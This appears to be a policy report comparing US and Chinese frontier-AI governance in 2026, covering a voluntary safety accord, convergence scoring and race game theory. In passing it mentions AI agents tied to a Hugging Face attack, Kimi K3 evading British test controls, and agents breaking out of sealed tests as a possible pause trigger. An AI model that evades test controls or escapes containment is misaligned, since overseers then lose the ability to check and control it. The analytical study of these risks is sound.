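Trump described the accord as "morally binding" (Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*). A company can ignore it without legal penalty, but falsely claiming to have followed it is riskier. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that regulators or private parties could sue over unfair or deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company misled investors. For example, if Google falsely told shareholders that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the offence would be the false statement, not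 the missing audit.

The accord may also affect companies that did not sign it, because customers could write its four layers into contracts and a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer does. The signatories want every company that trains and deploys frontier models to adopt the layers, and they accept that it "may make sense" to turn them into law over time. Such a law could include audit duties like those in state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but the accord does not commit anyone to supporting one.

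### A new name and a task force

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. It places no duties on companies and sets no penalties. In a post on 8 October, Trump said the White House regarded anyone who still used the old term as "THE ENEMY", but he did not threaten any particular punishment.

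For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, which covers systems as ordinary as an email spam filter. An official who wanted to write a rule only for superintelligence in the researchers' sense would need another word.

The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact, and told him to consider whether it should change or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. This instruction could make the order matter more, because if Congress adopted a narrower definition, some products could fall outside laws that now cover them. The order does not say whether the White House must publish the proposal.

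The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' target date for board reviews under the accord. The Force is to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

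Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, cites officials who said the Force would leave industry as the main manager of AI risks. Under its charter, the Force must review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and suggest a stronger federal response that uses existing powers. Better incident reporting would be useful, especially for the new channel with Beijing, but the federal government has no general power to make developers report accidents or to delay a dangerous model.

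Clayton, who leads the Force, has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. A task force with this view could recommend tests or reports, but it would have trouble recommending a slowdown.

### The FTC inquiry and Trump's November remark

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has the most legal power of any part of Washington's response. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It could, for instance, compare what a developer told customers about its safeguards with the developer's test results.

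The inquiry, however, is weak evidence of how Washington responded to the slowdown appeals, because it began before them. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has announced no charges or new rules as a result. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating some of the companies that the Force expects to manage AI's risks.

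On 8 November, five days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and offered to work with Democrats on them. He added that regulation must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that the level of safeguards he would accept remained unclear.

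He had said something similar on 13 September and withdrawn it a day later, so the remark was less of a change than it seemed. The election matters more because Democrats will decide which AI bills reach the floor of the next Congress, and Trump may then have to sign or veto a safety law.

### Beijing's charge against the American companies

Two days after Amodei's essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. State newspapers questioned the three executives' motives more directly. China Daily called their appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called Anthropic's position a "Cold War playbook".

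The charge has some basis. In the same essay, Amodei asked for tighter limits on Chinese developers, partly to keep the American lead. Even an equal slowdown would favour whoever was ahead. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind. If both countries worked at half speed, a laboratory that far behind would need 16 months to reach the American leader's current level.

The three executives could slow only their own companies, and if Chinese developers carried on, the American lead would shrink. A purely self-interested American company would have asked for stricter chip controls without calling for a slowdown.

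In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, Chinese experts argue more broadly that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal to do so both aim to contain China. This claim seems hard to disprove, since it treats opposite policies as evidence of the same aim.

China Daily did support the planned AI talks in its editorial and said the two countries should work together on dangers that neither could manage alone.

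### Warnings from Chinese officials

On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, TC260 published the third version of its safety framework, warning that AI might improve itself faster than people could control. Amodei had cited the same danger. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, quoted by CNA, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping told the authorities to pay close attention to risks within AI itself and risks from its use, and said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. He spoke before OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and his 2023 initiative had already called for human control. He was therefore restating an existing concern more than responding to the incidents.

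Two other officials gave more specific warnings. On 1 September, Wang Lihong warned on behalf of the CAC about models that behave as the American agents had. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more worried about what foreigners might do with AI. In an essay published on 13 September in a magazine run by the CAC, he wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime.

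A government has a reason to slow down if it fears losing control of its own models, but if it mainly fears its rival's models, it has a reason to build better ones for defence. Chen called for stronger AI security but did not ask Chinese developers to wait. He also complained that some countries used "national security" as an excuse to deny others technology.

Senior Chinese advisers were still rejecting calls for a slowdown in December. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount". He wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding back progress because of "one concern or another".

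### Liu Chong's proposal

The Chinese proposal closest to Amodei's came from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to Chen's ministry. Liu proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for frontier AI, including when training should slow or stop. Unlike Guo and Gao, he therefore accepted that a pause might sometimes be right.

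To make such an agreement work, both governments would have to define the trigger in terms that testers could measure. It might be an agent breaking out of a sealed test in more than a fixed share of attempts, since "signs of losing control" would be too vague. Negotiators could start from the Shanghai laboratory's red lines, which already specify when a developer should suspend work. Each government would also need a way to check what happens inside the other country's laboratories, perhaps something like Amodei's evaluators.

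Liu's proposal is not Chinese policy. Given CICIR's ties to the security ministry, officials probably at least tolerate the discussion, but those ties do not show that Chen or Xi would accept the proposal's terms.

### What each government refused, accepted and made binding

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Slower frontier development | Trump refused | The foreign ministry dismissed the appeals |
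| Outside evaluators | Voluntary audits; no continuing access to training | Optional outside assessments; no embedded evaluators |
| Official warnings | Trump calls the risks manageable | Xi and regulators warn about loss of control |
| Cooperation with the other government | Dialogue and incident channel | Dialogue and incident channel |
| New binding duties on frontier training, mid-September to early December | None known | None known |

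During these months, the US government issued a binding rule on remote access to American chips, but it restricts Chinese customers, not American laboratories. China was still preparing its mandatory standard for AI agents. The strongest existing legal limits remained California's law for American frontier developers and the checks before public release for Chinese ones.

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the September summit, also advised against ruling out a slowdown by the two leaders. By early December, Trump and Xi had agreed to talk but had not agreed to any slowdown.

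### The critics

According to Nolan, smaller American AI companies were unhappy that the government kept its rulebook for frontier models private. The largest companies attend the meetings, so they can prepare for tests that startups have not seen. The accord has a milder version of the same problem. Its text is public, but its six signatories will work out standards that other developers may later have to meet.

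Another complaint is that developers have too much control over how their own safety is judged. Outside audits partly address this, provided that the auditor has enough access and somebody acts on a bad report. Supporters of the accord can fairly reply that it took effect faster than any statute could have. By December the companies had a deadline for hiring auditors, while Congress had not passed a bill.

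In the CBS interview, Trump criticized China for having "no guardrails". He was wrong about chatbots, which Chinese companies must test and register before releasing them to the public, but closer to the truth about training. Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, but no rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. The new framework asks developers to check safety during training but does not require it.

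Other critics point to China's open-weight models, which users can pass on with little oversight. Kimi K3's evasion of British test controls suggests that the danger is not only theoretical. Chinese developers reply that open models help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack because the more restricted American models had proved less useful. But if an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because it had not released their weights.

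## Do the two policies measure as converging?

Since the early 1960s, political scientists have studied whether countries' policies grow more alike (Holzinger and Knill, *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, 2005). *Introduction* (Knill, 2005) defines policy convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more features of a policy, such as its goals or instruments, across a given set of governments over a given period. This definition is so broad that two researchers can apply it to the same governments and reach opposite conclusions. A 2005 review by Heichel, Pape and Sommerer, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Heichel, Pape and Sommerer* (2009), found that studies often reported convergence but disagreed about its extent. It concluded that differences in subject, period and method made an overall assessment impossible.

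### What the measures become with two countries

Knill describes four types of convergence, which researchers usually name after Greek letters. Most were designed for groups of countries, and they become simpler when there are only two:

| Type | With many countries | With two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Falling dispersion (sigma) | The spread of their scores shrinks | The gap between them shrinks |
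| Catching up (beta) | Laggards change faster than leaders | The one behind gains on the one ahead |
| Changed ranking (gamma) | Their order changes | They swap places or they don't |
| Approach to a model (delta) | They move closer to a chosen example | Each moves closer to the example, but not necessarily to the other |

Sigma convergence, the most common type, usually means a fall in the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If two countries score a and b, each lies |a − b|/2 from the average, so the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores.

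Knill warns that catching up does not always reduce dispersion. With two countries, it fails to do so only if the laggard overtakes the leader by at least the original gap. If the leader is ahead by d points and the laggard gains x points more than the leader does, the new gap is |d − x|, which is smaller than d when x is between 0 and 2d. A laggard that starts 2 points behind and gains 5 more than the leader ends up 3 points ahead.

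If researchers measure convergence by movement toward a model, the result depends on which model they choose. If the model scores 10 and one country goes from 8 to 9 while the other goes from 2 to 3, both are closer to the model but still 6 points apart. The European Union's AI Act would be an obvious model for caution, but neither Washington nor Beijing has tried to copy it.

For the United States and China, the gap is therefore the most useful measure. Holzinger and Knill also measure the direction of change by whether the average moves up or down. In their terms, "convergence at the top" requires a smaller spread and a higher average. They usually put strict regulation at the top, but the scale below puts acceleration there, so convergence on acceleration requires a smaller gap and a higher average.

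Holzinger and Knill also warn that direction makes sense only for policies that come in degrees. A pollution limit can be stricter or laxer, but it is usually hard to say which of two different instruments is stricter. The same problem arises with Virginia's tax exemption for data centres and Shenzhen's compute vouchers, which have no inherent ranking.

### Goals, instruments, spending and outcomes

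A policy also has several parts that can converge separately. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) cites a 1991 article by Colin Bennett that distinguishes a policy's content, the style in which a government makes it, and its outcomes. Other researchers separate goals from instruments. For AI policy, spending should also be compared separately, because governments with the same goal and similar instruments may commit very different sums.

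Adoption policy shows how much the choice matters:

- Goals: both governments want AI to spread through the economy, and both said so more clearly in 2025 than in 2023.
- Instruments: China uses numerical targets, vouchers and state-owned companies, while the United States relies mostly on sandboxes, voluntary standards and fewer rules.
- Spending: state money makes up a much larger share of computing investment in China.
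- Outcomes: these can differ from policy altogether. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University writes in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the share of Chinese businesses using cloud computing is half the American share, even though China has strong cloud companies.

Comparing only the two governments' goals would show convergence, but comparing only their spending probably would not. Holzinger and Knill restrict their analysis to the policies that governments adopt, because outcomes depend on many things besides policy and adopting a programme is a poor predictor of carrying it out. The worked example below is also limited to adopted policies.

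Knill cites the political scientist Peter Hall's argument that ideas are the hardest part of a policy to change, because policymakers' beliefs are deeply embedded, while instruments and their settings are easier to adjust. US and Chinese adoption policy does not fit this argument well, since the stated goals have converged more than the instruments have. One explanation is that a government can write "adoption" into a plan without changing what its officials believe or how it spends money.

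### Scoring the two governments

The scores below run from −2, for strong caution, to +2, for strong acceleration. A score of −2 means that a model or its release must wait, or that the government accepts binding international limits. A score of +2 means that the government commits large resources, sets firm targets or legally prevents restrictions. Scores of −1 and +1 are for weaker measures. Zero means that there is no real policy or that opposing measures roughly cancel out.

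The table covers only national governments. The row on duties leaves out tests to avoid counting China's security assessment twice. The middle date is 31 July 2025, eight days after the US AI Action Plan and five days after China's Global AI Governance Action Plan. The first two dates fall on either side of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that China's leaders became much more confident about their country's position in AI after the breakthrough.

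| Dimension | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on frontier developers: US | −1: an order requires reports on large training runs | +1: Trump has revoked the duty and wants agencies to repeal other obstacles | 0: no standing duty, but an export-control order held back two Anthropic models |
| Binding duties on frontier developers: China | −1: registration and liability for public services, but no duties on training | −1: little change | −1: more labelling and higher fines, but still no duties on training |
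| State testing: US | −1: a new safety institute; companies must share their own test results | −1: voluntary tests before release | −1: voluntary tests, with few published results |
| State testing: China | −2: a security assessment before public release | −2: the same, with numerical pass marks | −2: the same |
| Adoption policy: US | 0: support for federal use of AI, balanced by safeguards | +1: sandboxes and help for particular industries, but no target | +1: agency strategies, but still no national target |
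| Adoption policy: China | +1: general support for industrial AI | +1: AI Plus exists, but has no published targets | +2: 70% and 90% targets, ministry programmes and vouchers |
| State compute: US | 0: a shared-computing pilot, ordered but not yet running | +1: the pilot is running and federal sites are open to data centres | +1: the Genesis Mission, still small beside private spending |
| State compute: China | +1: eight planned computing hubs | +2: a 60 billion yuan national AI fund as well | +2: a national network and heavy spending by state telecoms companies |
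| International limits: US | −1: endorsed the Bletchley Declaration | +1: refused the Paris declaration and opposes burdensome rules abroad | 0: rejects global rules but accepts a dialogue and incident channel with China |
| International limits: China | −1: endorsed Bletchley and called for human control | −1: proposed a larger UN role | −1: still supports UN governance and accepts the same dialogue and channel |

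Biden's reporting duty scores −1 rather than −2 because nobody had to wait for an official's approval. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, likewise describe it as "basic safety reporting requirements". China's tests score −2 because they can delay a release, even though they mostly concern political content. If the scores counted only protection against dangerous models, China's would be much closer to zero.

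China's score on international limits stays the same in 2026, even though the World AI Cooperation Organization it proposed now has founding members. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organization, a year after China proposed it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its stated purposes include safe and fair AI development, but joining an organization with that purpose does not amount to accepting a limit on one's own developers.

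### Calculating the gap and the level

The mean absolute gap ignores which country is ahead. If U is the American score on a dimension and C the Chinese one:

gap = sum of |U − C| over the five dimensions ÷ 5

level = sum of all ten scores ÷ 10

In late 2023 the gaps on the five dimensions were 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 3 and average 0.6. The ten scores added up to −5, giving a level of −0.5. The other dates work the same way:

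| | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | −0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Chinese average | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean level | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Between late 2023 and late 2026, both governments moved toward acceleration, but their policies became less alike. The level rose by 0.6 points, and the gap between them grew by 0.4. Holzinger and Knill call this combination divergence with movement in the same direction.

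Measured from mid-2025 instead, the two policies converged slightly, but away from acceleration. The gap between them fell from 1.2 to 1.0, and the level also fell slightly. They converged mainly because the United States moved back toward the middle on duties and international limits.

Holzinger and Knill's third measure, the scope of convergence, is the number of countries and policies involved. Because this report compares only two countries, only the number of policies can vary. From late 2023 to late 2026, the gap between the US and China did not shrink on any of the five dimensions, and it grew on duties and international limits. Measured from mid-2025 instead, the gap shrank on duties and international limits, grew on adoption, and stayed the same on testing and computing.

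In late 2026 the two governments were a full point apart on every dimension. The United States scored higher on duties, testing and international limits, and China scored higher on adoption and computing. Averaging each country's scores before comparing them would cancel out most of these differences, leaving averages of 0.2 for the United States and 0 for China.

### Changing one score or the weights

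The convergence measured since mid-2025 depends on one score, the US score for international limits in late 2026. The table puts it at 0 because Trump accepted a dialogue and an incident channel with China. But in Shenzhen he also rejected global regulation, and his government had voted against the UN's scientific panel. An analyst who gave those positions more weight could reasonably score the United States +1. The gap would then be 1.2 and the level +0.2, the same as in mid-2025, so the table would show no convergence since then.

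The longer comparison, from late 2023 to late 2026, is more robust. Counting California's SB 53 would lower the American score on binding duties in late 2026 from 0 to −1 and reduce the gap to 0.8, still above the 0.6 of late 2023. A one-point change in any score moves the gap by at most 0.2, so at least two scores would have to change to remove the divergence and three to turn it into convergence. This is possible because several scores are debatable, but the changes would all have to reduce the divergence.

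The direction of change between mid-2025 and late 2026 also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. If adoption counts three times as much as each of the other dimensions, as it might for a government that cares most about economic growth, the gap rises from 0.86 to 1.0 and the level rises from 0.43 to 0.5. With equal weights, both fall. But no choice of weights produces convergence since late 2023, because the gap did not narrow on any dimension over that period.

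Leaving out everything except adoption and state compute produces the best case for convergence on acceleration:

| Adoption and compute only | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Level | +0.5 | +1.25 | +1.5 |

On these two dimensions, the gap halved between late 2023 and mid-2025 while the level rose. But even this result depends on the choice of middle date, because the State Council published its adoption targets only in late August. If the middle date were a month later, China would score +2 on adoption, the gap would be 1.0, and the scores would show no convergence.

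Whole-number scores also hide smaller changes. China added labelling requirements, fines and rules for artificial companions, yet its score for binding duties stays at −1. Half points would show some of this tightening, but they would also create more borderline cases. If several analysts scored the same evidence independently, they could at least measure how often they disagree.

### What the existing datasets can measure

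The largest recent study of convergence in AI strategies, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), examined 74 national documents from many countries and three regional ones. For each document, Faveri and Bhasin recorded 1 if a particular goal, approach (a means of reaching the goals) or principle was present and 0 if it was absent. They then added up the results by year of publication.

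They found broad agreement on research and growth and much less on rights and regulation:

| Item | National strategies containing it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin call the pattern "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments adopt similar broad language but differ in the particulars. This describes American and Chinese adoption policy well. Their method is less suited to measuring a policy's strength, because it gives a single sentence about research the same weight as a funded national programme. They also left out strategies not in English, which is a serious limitation for studying China.

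Their yearly total for an item can also rise without any government changing its position, because more countries publish strategies in some years than in others. Measuring convergence between two governments would require comparable documents from both at each date.

#### Reading the documents closely

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared the United States and China directly, using 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024 and read in their original languages. They labelled each document line by line by risk and method of governance, then judged whether the two countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

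Overlap was at least moderate on every major category of risk except privacy. It was strong on transparency toward users, for example, because both the American risk framework from NIST and TC260's document on generative AI call for informing users about a system. However, only TC260's document is tied to a compulsory assessment.

Siddiqui and colleagues used close reading to find subjects for dialogue, and the method suits that purpose well. Their study cannot show convergence because it covers only one period, which ended before Trump revoked Biden's order. The sample contained about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, partly because it included white papers from a wider range of Chinese companies. The researchers checked uncertain cases together but did not calculate how consistently they had labelled the passages.

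They also summarise an earlier comparison by Giardini and Fritz (2024) that looked more closely at policy instruments. It found that American and Chinese rules had similar aims on algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity, but that the United States tended to prohibit particular conduct, while China required licences for some AI systems.

#### Counting laws

Siddiqui and colleagues took their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), an MIT project has classified more than 1,000 AGORA documents. It scored each document from 1 to 3 for how extensively it discusses each of 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

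These scores can help find subjects that policymakers have neglected, but they measure how much a document discusses a subject, not its legal force. A voluntary guide with three pages on cyberattacks could score higher than a statute that bans something in one sentence. AGORA also includes proposed and enacted federal laws, so a simple count would count a failed bill the same as a law in force.

The AGORA archive usually leaves out general laws that also affect AI. This is sensible for an archive, but it makes AGORA poorly suited to measuring caution. An analyst who relied on it could miss the export-control law behind the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models and the consumer-protection law behind the FTC's inquiry.

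The number of policy documents can even rise when a government removes requirements. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed a duty, but the revocation itself counts as another AI policy document.

#### Counting words

Other researchers use topic models, software that sorts texts by finding words that often occur together, such as "chip", "factory" and "supply". *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) cites one such comparison of Chinese, American and European policies, which found significant differences in priorities. The study of local governments summarised in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026) likewise found that the two countries' national texts emphasised different goals and instruments.

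Software can process far more documents than people can read, and it applies the same rules to each, but it can miss a subject when governments change their vocabulary for political reasons. A search of the US AI Action Plan for "AI safety" would find nothing, although Just Security points out that the plan covers similar concerns with phrases such as "interpretability, control, and robustness" and "novel national security risks".

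Washington's switch to the term "Super Intelligence" creates a worse problem, because a researcher who still searched for "artificial intelligence" could conclude that the government had almost stopped making AI policy. Ambiguous Chinese words such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", also make the two countries' policies harder to compare.

#### Assessing readiness

The World Internet Conference report, written mainly by researchers in Beijing, avoids some of these problems by examining the arrangements governments have made. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting and sharing AI incidents.

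This assessment comes closer to measuring policy than a word count does. But it measures how prepared a country is to manage risks, and a country can become better prepared while speeding up AI. The World Internet Conference also warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The results cover only one date, so nobody can yet use them to measure convergence. The organisers plan an annual series, and a second edition with the same indicators could make that possible.

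### Why informed observers disagree

The strongest claim of convergence comes from Just Security's comparison of the two July 2025 plans. It finds the same three aims in both: faster domestic adoption, government support for exports and open models, and management of risks without slowing development. On safety, it describes an "odd kind of convergence", because Washington had made safety a lower priority while Beijing was slowly paying more attention to dangerous models.

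Just Security describes the agreement on adoption as new. In its account, the Biden administration had done less to spread AI through particular industries, and China's leaders turned to adoption only after their crackdown on technology companies, when they needed economic growth. The adoption scores are consistent with this, since they differed by one point in late 2023 and were equal by the end of July 2025.

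The comparison is weaker on instruments, because China addressed its Global AI Governance Action Plan largely to other countries. The AI Plus opinions, which China published a month later, would have been a closer match for the American plan. Siddiqui and colleagues left international declarations out of their sample because they wanted to know what each government was telling people at home.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, he criticises the American idea of a contest with a single finish line. He writes that the United States and China "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership" (version carried by QOSHE, 2026). He sees separate competitions over the best models, computing infrastructure, global standards and the use of AI in machines, and thinks each country could lead in some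 of them. He calls the likely result an asymmetric form of bipolarity.

Kahl had developed this argument earlier with Jim Mitre in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which distinguished at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy. On this view, asking whether two countries are in "the" race wrongly assumes that there is only one.

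Much of Kahl's evidence concerns market positions. He estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, a ratio of seven to one. Wu Hequan's estimate of the two countries' shares of global computing capacity gives a ratio of only about two to one, but it covers countries' computing in general rather than companies' AI computing. Neither estimate measures policy, and neither can show convergence without a comparable figure from an earlier year.

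CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* also finds that the two countries are taking different paths, but looks mainly at investment. It describes an American bet that frontier AI will soon raise productivity enough to justify historic levels of spending, while China makes narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products. Writing for Brookings, Kyle Chan similarly describes Chinese companies pursuing efficiency, adoption and physical products.

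Companies can converge even when governments do not. The newsletter article *AI Strategy Convergence* argued in late 2025 that American laboratories were paying more attention to consumer products and profits, while Chinese companies were finding they needed frontier models to improve their products. Its examples include OpenAI's addition of apps to ChatGPT, which resembled the mini-programs in China's WeChat, and Alibaba's plans for superintelligence. Most of this evidence concerns business strategy, but the article also argues that both governments were making it easier to build data centres and power lines, which is evidence about infrastructure policy only.

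| Source | What it mainly compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Aims and proposed measures in mid-2025 | Convergence |
| QOSHE (Kahl) | Positions in several technologies and markets | Different paths |
| CSIS | Investment | Different paths |
| Brookings (Chan) | Companies' technical choices and adoption | Different paths |
| *AI Strategy Convergence* | Companies' business strategies | Convergence |

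Most of these findings are compatible. Washington and Beijing could both decide to promote adoption, as Just Security says, while their companies kept the different strengths that Kahl describes. Chan and the newsletter both examine companies but conflict, perhaps partly because they give weight to different ones. The newsletter treats Alibaba's pursuit of superintelligence and DeepSeek's advances as signs of a wider shift, while Chan treats the heads of both companies as exceptions.

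## Is rivalry the cause?

On adoption and computing, both governments have moved toward acceleration since 2023. A common explanation is that each is afraid of losing to the other. This race-pressure argument needs four premises:

1. Each government thinks that falling behind would cost it more than an accident.
2. Each expects the other not to hold back.
3. Each changes its policy in response to what the other does.
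4. Causes at home are not enough to explain the changes.

If all four are true, each government will choose speed even if it would prefer that both were careful.

### The game behind the argument

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are trying to build superintelligence. Each can race, or pause to work on safety. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster in which each state loses C. There is no such risk if the winner paused. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and, in the winner-takes-all version, the loser gets 0.

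Two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice. With one of the model's settings, a state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time, so racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| C = 1 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **US races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

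The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused.

Suppose that both governments fear an accident more, and C is 5:

| C = 5 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **US races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

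When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state does better by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above about 8.9, pausing is the better choice whatever the other state does.

The incentive to race also depends on how bad losing is. If a safe loser gets 0.3 instead of 0, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. A government that expects AI to spread like electricity, with benefits for latecomers, therefore has less reason to race than one that expects the winner to dominate the world.

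Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more plausible. Their evidence that this fear is growing is weaker than their model. The official actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked more than a year before their paper was published. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

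In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, fear of an accident does not affect the race. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff will probably survive, so a more destructive war makes waiting more attractive. But a state that waits in an AI race can still suffer from its rival's accident. Pausing alone does not reduce the risk of disaster in this model, and reduces it from 15% to about 12% in the one by Roussel and colleagues. A lone pause achieves little in either model, so a great deal depends on the second premise.

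In some models, the race follows from the assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula omits accidents, so a government that followed it would race no matter how dangerous racing was.

Governments might also race without facing any dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each get a payoff of 2 per round if both develop unsafely and 1 if both play safe. Without a risk of disaster, both prefer to race. Playing safe together leaves them better off overall only once the risk they can build up exceeds about 13%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two competing firms, likewise finds that racing is a stable outcome when the danger is low.

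A government that thinks accidents are unlikely would speed up even if it had no rival, which weakens the claim that rivalry is the cause. Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax, so China may be less of a reason for his refusal to slow down than he says.

The two governments also don't behave as the model predicts for a leader and a laggard. If the United States would win 73% of the time whenever both states made the same choice, it would do better to match a Chinese pause once C passed 0.4, while China would do better to match an American one only once C passed 2.8. The leader should therefore find it easier to hold back. But Trump gives the American lead as his reason for not holding back. In September 2026 he said he would rather not cooperate with China on the technology "because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*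 (2026). China, the laggard, has stricter checks before release than the United States.

### How each government sees the other

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race. The AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites similar statements by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

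Biden's officials believed in the race too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that in private they calculated every move to keep China from winning. Some of Trump's advisers take the race to AGI less seriously. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet Biden's administration imposed the reporting duty on frontier developers, and Trump's removed it. How strongly officials believe in a race therefore does not reliably predict how cautious their policy will be.

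They also mean different things by winning. For David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until 2026, winning meant having the world run on American technology. Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China could help the United States win in that sense, but it looks reckless to someone who expects the first country with AGI to dominate. Rendall and colleagues take the sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

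There is less evidence that Chinese officials see a race to AGI. In April 2026 Chan told a House committee that Chinese officials aimed to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy. The NDRC has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind that article, goes further, calling the race narrative a "dangerous fiction" that American actors created almost entirely by themselves.

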